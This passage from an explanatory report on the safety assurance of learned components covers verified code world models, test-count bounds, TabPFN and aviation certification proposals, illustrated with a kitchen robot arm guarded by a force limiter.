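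In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a language model write Python simulators for ten games, using the rules and some recorded games. They invented four of the ten so that the model could not have trained on them. Each recorded move became a test, and the model revised its code until it passed every test or ran out of attempts. A conventional planner using the simulator matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten games. On three worlds with known rules, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* reports code that was exact on all 24 simulations of 20 steps. With only 24 simulations, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends down to 86%.

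Tests on random situations can miss errors in the situations a planner seeks out. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A simulator without this rule could pass all its tests and be more than 98% accurate on the positions the planner visited. But the planner that used it won 40.4% of its games against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the true rules.

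If a share r of random games triggers a rule, the probability that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. For the tiebreak rule, 100 games all miss it 8% of the time. For a rule triggered in one random game in 10,000, the figure is 99%. In these experiments, more examples did not help the language models, which translated the rules they were given into code but did not infer the missing rule from recorded moves.

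Aguilar Martín also proves a bound for code that passes N random tests without an error. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new random test would reveal an error is at most ln(1/δ)/N. Bounding the error rate at 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests. The bound is again an average over the test conditions, so it has the same gap as calibration. In another game, built to show the problem, a faulty function passed 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games but lost every game against a competent opponent. Replacing one of the 2,000 games with a game by a trusted planner exposed the fault. For the arm, the engineers should therefore test the code on movements that the policy chooses as well as random ones.

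Some programs must also infer what they cannot observe, such as the weight in the arm's gripper. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model proposes code for the hidden state, and a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about that state, scores the code against the observations. Giving the objects meaningless names had no detectable effect on the programs. But in Zou and Liu's regressions, the models contributed nothing useful once the feature names were removed. Renaming is therefore an easy way to test whether a result comes from the supplied data or from what the model learned in pretraining.

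In Domke's method, a language model writes perhaps a thousand probabilistic programs for a problem, and the method weights each one by how well it predicts the observations. In one example, a user has recorded 22 days of weather and wants the probability of rain the next day. A plain average of the programs' predictions gave 0.573. The weighted average gave 0.793, because one program that captured runs of wet and dry days got most of the weight. Between 0.4% and 97% of the programs ran, depending on the problem. If none of the programs is right, the weighting can only favor those that are least wrong.

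If a component was trained on published data, the builder can check whether a calibration clip or an observation was in the corpus. This lets the builder avoid double counting exact copies and makes near-copies easier to find. The verifier still has to measure ε. Choosing such a component also limits capability, since the most open models handle only text.

**A known generator.** Developers can also pretrain a model entirely on artificial data. TabPFN is a network that reads a small table of examples and predicts a missing column for new rows. Its developers trained it on artificial tables from a program that draws random cause-and-effect relationships and generates data from them. A verifier can therefore read and run the program that defines the training distribution. A tester can show with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most one generated table in 100,000 by running it on about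 300,000 new tables without a failure. This takes computing time but no real-world measurements. Because the generated tables contain no real observations, pretraining on them also cannot cause such observations to be counted twice, although later fine-tuning on real tables could.

Real tables may not resemble the artificial ones TabPFN was trained on. Zou and Liu included TabPFN in their comparison, with 20 rows of training data per problem. On California housing prices, its error was 0.817, compared with 1.726 for a linear model with the best classical prior and 1.093 for one with a prior that pooled the answers of both language models. Most of the linear models' error came from a few extreme houses. On the other three datasets, TabPFN did worse than the best linear model, so its known training distribution did not make it reliably more accurate. For the arm, a physics simulator would generate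 the training data, which could cover rigid mugs but not much about people.

### What safety assessors ask of training data

Aviation has the most developed proposals for certifying learned components. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the US regulator and industry standards. They call for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. An assessor can judge this only against a description of the conditions in which the system will operate. The report concentrates on networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, so a video model pretrained on unlabelled web clips falls outside its focus. It also leaves open how much evidence is enough.

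In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), from the autonomous-flight company Xwing and Stanford University, propose requiring a certification set that a separate team keeps and the developers never see. The applicant has to confirm that no example from it was used to develop the model. Durand and colleagues recommend the same traceability for open-source pretrained models, which few developers of web-scale models would allow. But they also argue that an assessor needs only a working copy of the model and the certification data. On this view, the training data matter mainly because they might overlap with the test data. Private recordings from the kitchen where the arm works would avoid that overlap even if the training corpus stayed secret.

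The required number of tests is harder to meet. In Durand and colleagues' example of a system that helps an aircraft land, the system may fail to detect the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. Confirming this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. For failures that could destroy the aircraft, the limit is one in a billion, and confirming it would take three billion approaches. They therefore give the learned model a small task and surround it with conventional software that checks its output.

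In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call guaranteed safe AI speculative. Their main principle is to trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with simpler components that engineers can fully understand. They compare this to how engineers already handle "Software Of Uncertain Pedigree", meaning programs that lack the development records needed for certification. However, many guards need to perceive their surroundings, so they depend on machine learning themselves.

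The arm can have a guard that does not rely on vision, such as a force limiter that stops the joints when they meet resistance. Suppose tests show that the limiter prevents injury in all but 1 in 1,000 of the collisions this arm could cause. The bound of 0.015 for ten seconds then becomes a risk of injury of at most 0.000015. If the claim holds for six such periods in a row, the risk for a minute is at most 0.00009, just below the target of 0.0001. Engineers can test the limiter on a dummy hand, whatever data the component was trained on. The limiter would not protect anyone from boiling water spilled from a tipped pan, so that hazard would need another guard or a much smaller ε.
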